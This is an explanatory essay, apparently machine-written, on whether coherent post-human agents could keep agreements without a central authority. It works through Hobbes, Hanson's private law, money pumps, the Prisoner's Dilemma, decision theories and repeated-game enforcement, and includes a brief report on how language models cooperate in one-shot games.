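# Can fully rational post-human agents cooperate through mathematical contracts and local arbitration without a central authority?

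## What is being claimed, and about what kind of agent?

Political philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people can keep agreements when no government will punish a breach. The usual answer is that strangers cannot trade or cooperate on a large scale without a government. Some writers on the far future doubt that this would hold for post-humans, meaning enhanced people or artificial minds that descend from or succeed human beings and might reason far better than anyone alive today. On this view, post-humans would not need a state. They would write mathematically precise agreements, take occasional disputes to a local judge, and keep their word because they could see that doing so benefited them.

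In its strongest form the claim has five steps:

1. The agents are coherent. The choices of each fit one set of goals and one set of probabilities.
2. They share information, so they do not quarrel over facts.
3. They can write mathematical contracts, which are agreements precise enough for a program to decide what each party must do.
4. A local arbitrator settles whatever the contract leaves open. This is a judge whom the parties choose and who has no general power over others.
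5. So the agents need no central authority, a single body that can impose its rulings on everyone, whether or not they agreed to it.

Writers have defended parts of this, but the five together are a stipulation, not any one writer's doctrine. *Anarchy and Transhumanism* (Gillis 2020) traces the idea that improving ourselves and improving our social relations go together back to the early anarchist William Godwin. *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (Wilson 2004), a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, describes similar agents, perfect rationalists with consistent beliefs who in the long run achieve their goals more efficiently than anyone who decides ad hoc. But Wilson took the opposite view of the state. Wilson wrote that "the realities of posthuman existence" had gutted Wilson's former libertarian ideals, and thought that when goal-seekers conflict, by default the one with more resources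 wins.

They can do so because the steps cover what the agents know and can write down, but give no reason for an agent to obey the contract or the arbitrator.

### Hobbes's sovereign

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), gave the classic argument that only a state can fill that gap. Suppose Ann must pay Bo today for work that he will do next month. Once Bo has the money, the work takes effort and brings him nothing more. Ann can foresee this, so she does not pay, and a trade that would have helped them both never happens. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to make breaking an agreement worse for Bo than keeping it, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". According to *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), older ways of sustaining cooperation, such as helping kin or returning favours, do not work in large groups, and the social-contract tradition justifies central government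 as the third party that enforces contracts among strangers. Supporters of limited government have held this view too. Leeson's *Anarchy Unbound* (Cato Unbound, 2007), which argues against the view, attributes it to Adam Smith and even to Milton Friedman, who called government essential as an "umpire".

The argument does not require Bo to be stupid or cruel. He has calculated correctly, and a cleverer Bo would reach the same result sooner. This is why the argument threatens the claim about post-humans and appears in the dispute over conflict in space. In that dispute, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes an AI enforcer for every star system, while Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, expects post-humans to lose the inherited drives behind human wars.

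The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay applied the same reasoning to the state. According to a review of his book *Against Politics* in the Mises Review, he argued that if rational people break their agreements whenever they benefit from doing so, there is no reason to trust the state's agents, who are as self-interested as everyone else, to enforce agreements as their subjects intend. De Jasay also objected to founding the institution of contract on a contract. As an essay in Liberty Matters (2015) summarizes the objection, either the founding contract depends on an earlier contract, which depends on another, and so on without end, or the argument is circular.

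The objection looks sound, and it applies to sovereigns as well as to private law. A promise to obey an arbitrator is also a contract. Whether an order has a sovereign or a web of arbitrators, it must rest on a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to keep at every stage with no outside force. Hobbes needs such an agreement among the sovereign's officers, and the defender of private law needs one among the neighbours.

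### Hanson's private law

*Minimal Private Law*, a one-page paper by the economist Robin Hanson (1996), describes how an order without a sovereign might work. Each person may name a "law agent", a person or organisation that can agree on arbitrators before any dispute begins. If Ann's agent and Bo's agent have agreed that Carla will judge disputes between their clients, then Ann's complaint that Bo cheated her goes to Carla. Agents without a direct agreement might belong to larger coalitions that specify default arbitrators for disputes with other coalitions. They might also publicly post parts of contracts, to be joined with matching parts that others have posted.

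Carla has no police to enforce her ruling. If Bo ignores it, other people refuse to deal with him and with anyone who won't join in the refusal. Hanson relies only on "reputation and shunning" for enforcement. Bo can challenge Carla over the ruling, but that is a new dispute, which goes to whichever arbitrator they have in common. Two people who share no arbitrator have "no law between them".

Hanson wanted the contracts that name agents and arbitrators to be simple and literal, with very few grounds for setting them aside. Everyone must agree on little more than how to tell who is whose agent or arbitrator, and how strongly to shun a person who defies a ruling or who fails to shun such a person. Hanson gives no procedure by which a whole society could reach even this agreement. He also does not prove that the shunning would happen. He writes that there "should be" an equilibrium in which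 people rationally avoid those who flout rulings, but whether there is one remains an open question at this point.

The page mentions neither post-humans nor perfect rationality. Hanson did take the idea to transhumanists, who favour remaking human beings through technology, in *Moving Beyond Government "Solutions"* (1996), a message to the Extropians mailing list. He reminded readers that law without government is possible, "explicit but voluntarily agreed on". Many people feared that wholly private law would end in war, and Hanson himself was more cautious by *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), where he judged collusion a serious concern and proposed private law subject to anti-trust regulation. This compromise is sensible, but it gives up the strong claim because it requires a regulator.

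Designers of markets for AI agents have revived the argument. *AgentCity* (2026) quotes Hobbes's line about covenants and offers "the sword without the sovereign" through smart contracts, programs on a shared ledger that carry out their own terms. An agent that breaks its contract automatically loses a stake. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) says institutions should aim to make honesty "individually rational rather than merely socially desirable". Both the older and the newer designs still rely on some outside authority. In *AgentCity*, human adjudicators set the constitutional rules for all agents. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025) promises long-term collaboration without a central authority, but it lets a wronged agent take its records to an arbitration service or a court.

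### What makes an agent coherent

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent might care about, with higher numbers for outcomes it likes more. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines expected utility theory in these terms. Call a probability distribution over outcomes a prospect. The theory requires that there be some utility function u such that the agent likes prospect X at least as much as prospect Y exactly when

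Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o),

where the sums run over all outcomes o, and p_X(o) is the probability of o under X. The definition leaves the content of the goals open. An agent may care about its own wealth, other people's happiness or the number of paperclips in the universe, and be perfectly coherent in each case.

An agent with no such function can be caught in a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start, minus some money. In Gustafsson's example, a new professor can have a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay, but prefers C to A, because the larger difference in pay outweighs the prestige. The dean gives the professor A, then offers to swap A for C,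 C for B, and B for A, charging $20 each time. The professor accepts each swap and ends up with A again, $60 poorer, and the dean can then repeat the offers.

A professor who knew the whole series in advance could escape by stopping at C. Gustafsson therefore gives a version in which the dean asks for money first. The professor can pay a small fee to keep A for certain. A professor who refuses will be offered B, and on refusing that too, a choice between C and A. A professor with foresight reasons backwards from this last choice. The professor would take C there, so the offer before it is in effect a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. Refusing to pay therefore leads to B, and the professor prefers A minus the fee to B. So the professor pays to keep A, even though refusing both B and C would have kept it for free.

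Beliefs can go wrong in a parallel way. A Bayesian agent holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises its probability for a hypothesis H on new evidence E by Bayes' rule, P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E). If its probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can sell it a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds individually acceptable but that together lose it money whatever happens. The essay *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* gives the example of Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He will pay £50 for a bet that returns £100 if she is both. He will also accept £40 for a bet on which he must pay out £100 if she is an astrophysicist. The two bets leave him £10 down at the start. He gets none of it back if she is both, because the payouts cancel, or if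 she is not an astrophysicist, because neither bet pays out. If she is an astrophysicist but not an activist, he loses £110.

Joachim's mistake is one of logic, since being both things entails being the first. An agent that never makes such a mistake has to be logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows, without effort. The claim makes this very demanding assumption about its agents.

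Philosophers disagree about how much these examples prove. The essay that supplies Joachim argues that the examples fail, partly because a rational Joachim would repair his beliefs instead of betting on them. Gustafsson defends money pumps but concedes that for one axiom of the theory, Continuity, he has only something close to one. This disagreement matters little for the claim about post-humans, which stipulates that the agents are coherent.

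Sharing information is a further assumption, and it does not guarantee agreement. Suppose Ann starts out 50% confident that Bo is reliable and Dov starts out 10% confident. Both think that a reliable person always keeps promises and an unreliable one keeps half of them. After they see Bo keep a promise, Bayes' rule moves Ann to about 67% and Dov to about 18%. They still disagree, although they saw the same thing and neither made an error. Coherence does not rule this out, so one must also assume a common prior, meaning that agents would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information.

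A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Ann and Bo each read the same rule in private, both know the rule, but Ann may not know that Bo does. This matters when Ann will keep her side of an agreement only if she expects Bo to keep his, because Bo's choice may depend on what he expects of her.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists reduce Hobbes's problem to a table. Ann and Bo each choose whether to cooperate (keep the agreement) or defect (break it), without seeing the other's choice. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

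| | Bo cooperates | Bo defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bo cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bo defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for her whatever Bo does, so it is her dominant strategy. Bo faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy.

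The numbers in the table are utilities, so they already include everything each agent cares about, even concern for the other agent that comes from decency or foresight. If Ann minded Bo's loss enough to pass up the 5, the table would have a smaller number there and the game would not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Being rational, being able to commit, and facing enforcement

Discussions of ideal agents often conflate three properties, which the table helps to separate. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, takes rationality in advanced artificial minds to mean maximising expected utility. An agent that is rational in this sense defects in a single round of this game. Clifton observes that both prisoners would like to write a binding contract, but that defecting is rational if they cannot.

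Commitment is the power to bind one's own later choice in a way that others can rely on. An unconditional commitment to cooperate would not help Ann, since Bo would defect, taking 5 and leaving her with 0. She needs a conditional commitment, such as a contract that binds both to cooperate if both sign and binds nobody otherwise. If both sign, each gets 3. If either refuses, both are free to defect and each gets 1. As long as the contract actually binds both, signing can never leave Ann worse off, and a rational agent has every reason to sign.

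Enforcement changes an agent's payoffs without changing what it can do. Suppose somebody takes 3 from anyone who defects. A lone defector now ends with 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and two defectors end with −2 each, which is less than the 0 that either would get by cooperating alone, so cooperation dominates. Any certain penalty above 2 has this effect. If the penalty is uncertain, its size times its probability must exceed 2, so a penalty of 3 must fall on defectors more than two-thirds of the time. Hobbes's sovereign and Hanson's shunning neighbours are rival ways to impose a large enough penalty.

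Clifton gives an example in which better reasoning would not help. Two countries want the same indivisible holy site and agree to draw lots for it instead of fighting. Neither country is ignorant of anything or makes a mistake, but after the draw the loser has no reason to concede unless some commitment holds it to the result.

One could make the ability to commit part of the definition of a sufficiently rational agent, but then coherent beliefs and preferences would not be enough to show that an agent is rational, and we would still have to explain how it binds itself. Clifton thinks advanced artificial minds may well be much better than people at binding themselves, for instance by letting others inspect copies of them or by building a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. These methods would have to be engineered, and Clifton warns that the ability to start a destructive conflict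 could arrive well before them.

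## Does immunity to Dutch books and money pumps make agents cooperate?

If an agent's betting odds obey the laws of probability, no bookmaker can draw up a set of bets that is certain to cost the agent money, given some restrictions on which bets count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this result, the converse Dutch Book theorem, to separate proofs that Lehman and Kemeny published in 1955. But the theorem covers only one agent's bets, so it doesn't establish whether two such agents will cooperate.

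Suppose Ann and Bo are back in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Ann thinks Bo will cooperate with probability q whatever she does. Cooperating is worth 3q to her, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is 1 + q more. Defecting is therefore better for her under any coherent belief about q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that she needs to know only her own payoffs to work this out. Bo's calculation is the same, so they both defect and get 1 each. Neither has broken an axiom, and neither can be money-pumped.

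### A Dutch book against two agents

Coherent agents can also lose money together to an outsider. Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and Bo thinks it is 0.3. A bookmaker sells Ann a ticket that pays 100 if it rains and Bo a ticket that pays 100 if it doesn't, at 60 each. Each thinks their own ticket has a 0.7 chance of paying, so they value it at 0.7 × 100 = 70 and expect to gain 10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so together they spend 120, get back 100 and lose 20.

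| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's net gain** | +40 | −60 |
| **Bo's net gain** | −60 | +40 |
| **Together** | −20 | −20 |

The bookmaker takes in 120 and pays out 100 whether or not it rains, and could charge more. If Ann's probability of rain is a and Bo's is a smaller b, she will pay up to 100a for her bet and he will pay up to 100(1 − b) for his. A bookmaker can therefore take almost 100(a − b) from the pair, which here is 40.

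Philosophers call this a Double Agent Dutch Book. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, reports David Christensen's view that it shows no failure of rationality in either agent, since the two may have started from different priors. Miller disagrees, comparing the pair to a computer system whose processors report different values for the same input, and considers this no less a failure than an ordinary Dutch book. On Miller's account, the two agents have no reliable way to fix the failure by themselves. If they split the difference, they assume without evidence that their errors exactly cancel. They would need a checker they both trust, or more agents to consult.

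Ann and Bo would do better to bet with each other. If each can place only one bet, Ann could pay Bo 50 for his promise to pay her 100 if it rains. Each would expect to gain 20, twice what the bookmaker offers, and together they would lose nothing. But this bet is a contract, and if it rains, Bo would rather keep the 100 he owes Ann. The bookmaker can charge the pair 20 because they trust him to pay and cannot trust each other.

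A common prior would stop the bookmaker from exploiting Ann and Bo, because they would then agree on the probability of rain whenever they had the same information. Merging into one agent with one set of probabilities would also stop this. But a common prior does not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, which can arise even when the two agree about everything.

### Superrationality

The calculation that led Ann to defect assumed that her choice tells her nothing about Bo's. Several writers have disputed this assumption. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the objection to Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two agents who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. If Ann and Bo are both perfect reasoners facing the same problem, they will make the same choice. They will then get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if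 they defect, so Ann should cooperate.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, called this superrationality and tested it on twenty friends. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all nineteen others. The payoffs were those in Ann and Bo's table, in dollars, so each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. Some of the six had not reasoned as Hofstadter hoped. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record in a magazine as a defector.

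One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, gave the standard causal objection. Nothing he did would affect the others, so he could treat their choices as fixed, and then defecting paid more. Hofstadter replied with an analogy to sealed envelopes that hold other people's answers to 507 ÷ 13. If you first get 49 and then correct it to 39, the answers in the envelopes do not change, but your opinion of what they are does. In the same way, he argued, someone who reasons their way to defecting should conclude that the others have too.

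This shows that perfect reasoners will act alike, but not that they will cooperate. If the argument for defecting is sound, both will find it and defect. Hofstadter gets to cooperation by asking which of the two matching outcomes is better for the reasoner, as though the reasoner could select one. Yet he also insists that nobody chooses the answer to a sum, and admits that the phrase "Take your pick" is "100% misleading". His best reply is that defecting undermines its own rationale, because a defector who hopes to collect 5 must suppose that the others reason differently. That reply works against a greedy defector, but not against one who expects everybody to defect and would rather have 1 than 0.

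The game theorist Ken Binmore objected to the premise that players think alike. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he argues that a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who think differently, and should be able to exploit their mistakes. Hofstadter's conditions are demanding, because his players must rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on that, and so on without end.

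Hofstadter saw how easily this could break down in another game, in which each of twenty people can press a button to get $100 for certain. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is the better bet only if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10%. If they act independently, each must be about 89% likely to refrain. A slight doubt about the others is harmless at first, but a player who notices it in himself will suspect that everyone else has it too, and the cleverest players will notice it soonest.

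### Evidential, causal and functional decision theory

Cooperating can be Ann's better choice even if Bo is not her exact copy. Let r be the probability that his choice matches hers. Cooperating is worth 3r to her, and defecting is worth 5(1 − r) + r, or 5 − 4r, so cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, about 71%.

This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges each option by the probabilities of the outcomes given that it chooses that option. Causal decision theorists object that Ann's cooperation would be evidence that Bo cooperates but would not cause him to. They use the probability that Bo would cooperate if Ann did, which is the same as the probability that he would if she defected. This probability is again a fixed q, so Ann defects even against an exact replica.

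Philosophers know the dispute mainly from Newcomb's problem. A player may take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both always adds $1,000, but people who do so usually find the closed box empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma faces a choice of this form, with the other player's move in place of the prediction. The accuracy needed for an evidential reasoner to take one box depends on the stakes, and with these amounts it is anything above 50.05%.

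Coherence does not determine whether an agent should use evidential or causal decision theory. Expected utility theory, as Gustafsson defines it, ranks probability distributions over outcomes but does not specify whether an act's distribution should be evidential or causal. An agent of either kind can have one utility function and one set of probabilities, and update by Bayes' rule. So two post-humans could fully satisfy step 1 of the claim and still differ on whether to cooperate with a copy of themselves.

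Functional decision theory, defended by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses prediction differently. The agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure and asks which output would have the best results wherever that procedure runs, including in a copy of itself or in the head of someone predicting it. The theory belongs to a family called logical decision theories, which Arbital, an online encyclopedia, introduces through Hofstadter's superrationality. If Ann and Bo run the same procedure, they must make the same choice, so Ann should cooperate. A statistical correlation between their choices, without a shared procedure, would not give her a reason to cooperate.

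The causal theorist will again answer that Bo's copy of the procedure is outside Ann's control. Another difficulty arises because the agents in the claim are logically omniscient. If Ann knows her own procedure and her situation, she already knows its output. Asking what would follow from a different output then means asking what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, and the theory's defenders have no generally accepted account of how to do that. Their best reply is the practical one that, among agents who can predict one another, those who follow the theory end up with 3 while causal reasoners end up with 1.

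*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine large language models respond to similarity in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. They then told each model how similar it was to its opponent, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% but always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the similarity score was 80%, then fell back to zero at higher scores.

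Some of the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They also had to guess what the other player would do if it did not follow them, most often assuming it would defect. If Bo always defects when not following Ann, cooperating is worth 3r to her and defecting is worth 1, so she should cooperate whenever r is above 1/3, rather than 5/7.

The models were also easy to mislead. Kundu and colleagues found that two of them responded even to scores that were random noise, and three cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A causal reasoner would gain from faking similarity to an agent that cooperates on so little evidence. Similarity may well support cooperation among copies of one system, but post-humans with different designs and histories could not assume they were similar.

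### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier's argument for cooperation relies on agents being able to see one another's dispositions. His constrained maximiser cooperates if the other party would cooperate in return, and otherwise defects. If everyone's disposition is visible, two constrained maximisers get a payoff of 3 each, while an agent disposed to defect gets only 1 when it meets one of them.

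Cooperation can be the better disposition even when agents read each other imperfectly. Suppose Bo is a constrained maximiser who reads Ann's disposition correctly with probability t. If she is disposed to cooperate with him, she gets 3 when he reads her correctly and 0 when he mistakes her for a defector, so her expected payoff is 3t. If she is disposed to defect, she gets 1 when he reads her correctly and 5 when he does not, so her expected payoff is 5 − 4t. The disposition to cooperate therefore has the higher expected payoff when t is above 5/7, the same threshold as for the evidential reasoner. Here, though, Ann's disposition has a causal effect on Bo through what he sees, so a causal decision theorist can agree that she should acquire the disposition to cooperate if she can.

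The causal objection returns when Ann has to act. Once Bo has read her disposition and decided to cooperate, Ann would get 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why either player should expect the other to carry out an intention when there is a benefit in ignoring it. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to have. That is hard to accept in general, since an agent can benefit from becoming disposed to do something foolish later. A better reply is that if Ann would defect at the last moment, she never had the disposition, and a good enough observer would have noticed. But then the whole argument depends on how well the observer can read her. People are at best partly readable, and a coherent mind could be entirely opaque.

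Gauthier's rule also doesn't determine whether two constrained maximisers will cooperate when they meet, since each will cooperate if the other would. Peter Danielson, who treated such agents as computer programs, wrote an approximation that cooperates with itself, and Barasz and colleagues later built programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will. Danielson also wrote a program that cooperates only with those who would defect if it did not. It does as well as Gauthier's agent against other conditional cooperators, and it gets 5 against anyone who cooperates unconditionally. When dispositions are visible, agents therefore gain by cooperating conditionally, and may also gain by exploiting unconditional cooperators.

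### Resolute choice

Suppose Ann has paid Bo for next month's work, and he would now rather not do it. David Hume described the same problem with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The one who gets help today has no reason to return it tomorrow, so neither helps, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". They fail to cooperate even though they act in turn and can see what the other has done.

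The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan one has adopted even though one would now rather drop it. A resolute Bo would do the work. Gustafsson discusses resolute choice because it seems to defeat money pumps. A resolute professor could plan to refuse all the dean's offers and keep the full professorship without paying. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all.

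In the plainest version, Bo works although he prefers not to. Gustafsson objects that Bo's preferences already cover everything he cares about, so he would be choosing what he himself thinks is worse. A defender can reply that the plan as a whole was good for Bo. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, he gets 3 by keeping the agreement and would have got 1 without one. Gustafsson answers that once Ann has paid, Bo can no longer choose to have no agreement. He has to choose between 3 and 5, and his reason for making the plan is irrelevant to that choice.

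In two further versions, adopting the plan changes Bo. In one he comes to prefer carrying it out, and in the other he loses the ability to do anything else. Gustafsson argues that neither version rescues the professor. Someone who must change their preferences to escape a money pump has conceded that something was wrong with them, and making oneself unable to depart from a plan is an extra option that the original problem did not include. Gustafsson also doubts that merely adopting a plan could remove the ability to depart from it.

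The objection about preferences need not trouble Ann, who wants the work done and doesn't care about defending Bo's earlier preferences. She needs Bo to be able to rewrite or bind himself. That ability is commitment, and Bo could lack it while being perfectly coherent. Hofstadter encountered the same distinction between coherence and commitment in a lottery that pays a billion dollars if exactly one of twenty people enters. Each person should roll a twenty-sided die and enter only on one particular number, but anyone who rolls badly is tempted to enter anyway. Hofstadter thought that a superrational player would hold back. For everyone else, he imagined a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result.

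In other versions, Bo cares about sticking to his plans. Some philosophers call this a second-order preference, but Gustafsson replies that it belongs among Bo's ordinary preferences, which are supposed to cover everything he cares about. Gustafsson also argues that it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it have lapsed. He acknowledges that this restricts what an agent may want and is not a purely formal requirement. In the sixth version, Bo has to follow his plan only as long as he does not prefer to drop it. This does not help Ann, because Bo does prefer to drop it.

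Whether a promise-keeper fits the stipulated kind of rationality therefore depends on why it keeps its promises. An agent that keeps them against its own preferences does not fit, because it picks the option with the lower expected utility. An agent that values keeping its word does fit, because the stipulation does not limit what an agent may value or include Gustafsson's restriction. If keeping his word is worth more than 2 to Bo, he will do the work. But then the 5 in his row of the table was wrong, and he and Ann were not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bo could be just as coherent without valuing his word at all, so Ann cannot infer from his coherence, before she pays him, that he will do the work.

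## When is it in each party's interest to keep a long agreement?

Bo has a reason to do the work if he expects to deal with Ann again. Suppose they play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each sees what the other did, and neither knows which round will be the last. Bo may then keep his word even if he places no value on keeping it, because he would lose Ann's cooperation in later rounds if he broke it.

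How much this matters to Bo depends on his discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which he multiplies a payoff for each round he has to wait. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 to him now, and the same payoff one round later is worth 2.43. A low δ can reflect impatience or a risk that the relationship will end. If Bo is perfectly patient but each round has a 10% chance of being the last, his δ is 0.9.

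### Permanent retaliation

Suppose Ann cooperates until Bo defects once, and then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. If Bo always cooperates, he gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If he defects now, he gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, since he can do no better than defect against someone who always defects. That is worth

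5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

With δ = 0.9, Bo keeps the agreement, because keeping it is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14. With δ = 0.4, Bo breaks it, because keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it is worth about 5.67.

In a single round, a penalty above 2 was enough to stop Bo from defecting if it was certain to be imposed. In a long agreement, the penalty is a loss of 2 in every later round, which is equivalent to losing 2δ / (1 − δ) now, or 18 if δ is 0.9. The agreement also has to survive unusual temptations. With the same δ, Bo would turn down a rare chance to get 20 by betraying Ann, but he would betray her for 22.

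Ann's threat is credible because she loses by cooperating alone once Bo is defecting in every round, so the agreement is self-enforcing even after a breach. A milder threat can also work. If both defect for two rounds after a breach and then resume cooperating, Bo loses 2δ + 2δ², which is more than his gain of 2 when δ is above about 0.62. Three rounds of defection are enough when δ is above about 0.54.

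### The folk theorem

Cooperation is one of many outcomes that patient agents can sustain in this way. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. James Friedman (1971) proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that are better for everyone than an equilibrium of the one-round game. They do this by threatening to switch to that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates.

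Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, allowed harsher punishments. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, since Ann can always defect. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable average payoffs above their minimax payoffs. This requires the players to play forever, know the payoffs, and see each other's past actions.

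The hard part of the proof is giving punishers a reason to punish. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the punisher loses 2 a round to hold the culprit's payoff at 0. To keep the punisher from giving up, someone would have to threaten a longer punishment, and whoever carried that out would have to face the threat of a still longer one. These threats eventually fail because players give distant rounds too little weight. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, both players punish each other for a set number of rounds and then return to the agreement. If either stops early, the punishment starts again.

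With three or more players this can fail. Suppose three players each press one of two buttons, and each gets 1 if all three press the same button and 0 otherwise. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by pressing different buttons. But all three always get the same payoff, so nobody can reward the punishers without rewarding the culprit too. No self-enforcing arrangement gives them an average payoff below 1/4, which is what they would get by pressing at random. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore add a condition, full dimensionality, that players' payoffs can vary independently enough to reward each punisher.

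Bad agreements can be self-enforcing under the same conditions as good ones. Suppose Ann agrees to cooperate in every round, while Bo cooperates in only two rounds out of every five and defects in the other three. Ann averages 1.2 a round and Bo 4.2. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever, which gives Ann 1 a round. When δ is 0.95, she does better to keep the agreement. Both defecting forever is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is.

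Hanson guesses that there "should be" an equilibrium in which people shun those who defy rulings. This guess is therefore reasonable if people are patient and can see who did what. But the same people could equally well sustain an equilibrium in which they shun anyone who refuses to pay a local bully.

### Last rounds, forgiveness and mistakes

Suppose Ann and Bo know that their agreement ends after 1,000 rounds. In the last round, neither has later rounds to consider, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 999 can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get by cooperating throughout. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, presents this as the Chainstore Paradox, in which repeating a game makes no difference.

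A little doubt about the other party's rationality can keep both parties cooperating for most of the agreement. A proof by Fudenberg and Maskin shows how when applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Bo is stubborn and will follow the grim trigger to the end. With v rounds left, Ann gets at most 5 + (v − 1) if she defects now. If she follows the grim trigger herself, she gets 3v against a stubborn Bo and at worst v − 1 against an ordinary one. When v is 250 or more, the 1% chance makes cooperating better for her. If Bo has the same doubt about Ann, they cooperate for at least the first 750 rounds.

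Agents who were certain of one another's perfect rationality could not benefit from such doubt, so in an agreement with a known end they would do worse than agents who were slightly unsure. The doubt can support bad outcomes as well as good ones. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, depending on what the irrational type does, it can support any outcome that endless play supports.

Forgiveness can also undermine the threat of retaliation. After a breach, the grim trigger leaves Ann and Bo with 1 a round each forever. Ann's threat is credible in the sense that she would not stop retaliating on her own, but both would gladly agree to forget the breach and go back to 3. If Bo expects them to renegotiate, he has no reason to fear the threat.

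Ann can avoid this with a punishment that benefits her. After a breach, Bo must cooperate for one round while she defects, and then they start again. She gets 5 in that round, so she has no reason to skip it. If Bo cheats, he gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so he keeps the agreement if δ is at least 2/3. After cheating, he accepts the punishment if δ is at least 1/3, because refusing earns him 1 now but only postpones the punishment. Protection against renegotiation raises the patience they need from 1/2 to 2/3.

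Mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of an accident that looks like a breach. Under the grim trigger, the first accident ends cooperation for good, on average after 20 rounds. With δ = 0.99, the agreement is then worth about 134 to each of them instead of 300. If they retaliate for only two rounds and then start again, it is worth about 282, and neither gains by cheating. They still need some retaliation, because without it Bo could cheat and blame an accident. When parties see only noisy results of one another's actions, some of this loss may remain no matter how patient they are.

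This repair works only if both of them see the accident. If only Ann sees it, her retaliation looks to Bo like an unprovoked breach, and he retaliates too. They may then never agree on who broke the agreement or whether the punishment is over. A judge who kept records could give them a shared account. Slow detection also weakens the threat, because Bo can collect 5 several times before Ann responds.

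### Agreements among strangers

Ann may never meet Bo again, so she cannot punish him herself. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members constantly change partners and know only what has happened to them. Members are deterred from defecting because anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone, and the breakdown eventually reaches the person who started it. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so in a community of 1,024, defection takes at least ten rounds to spread from one member to everyone.

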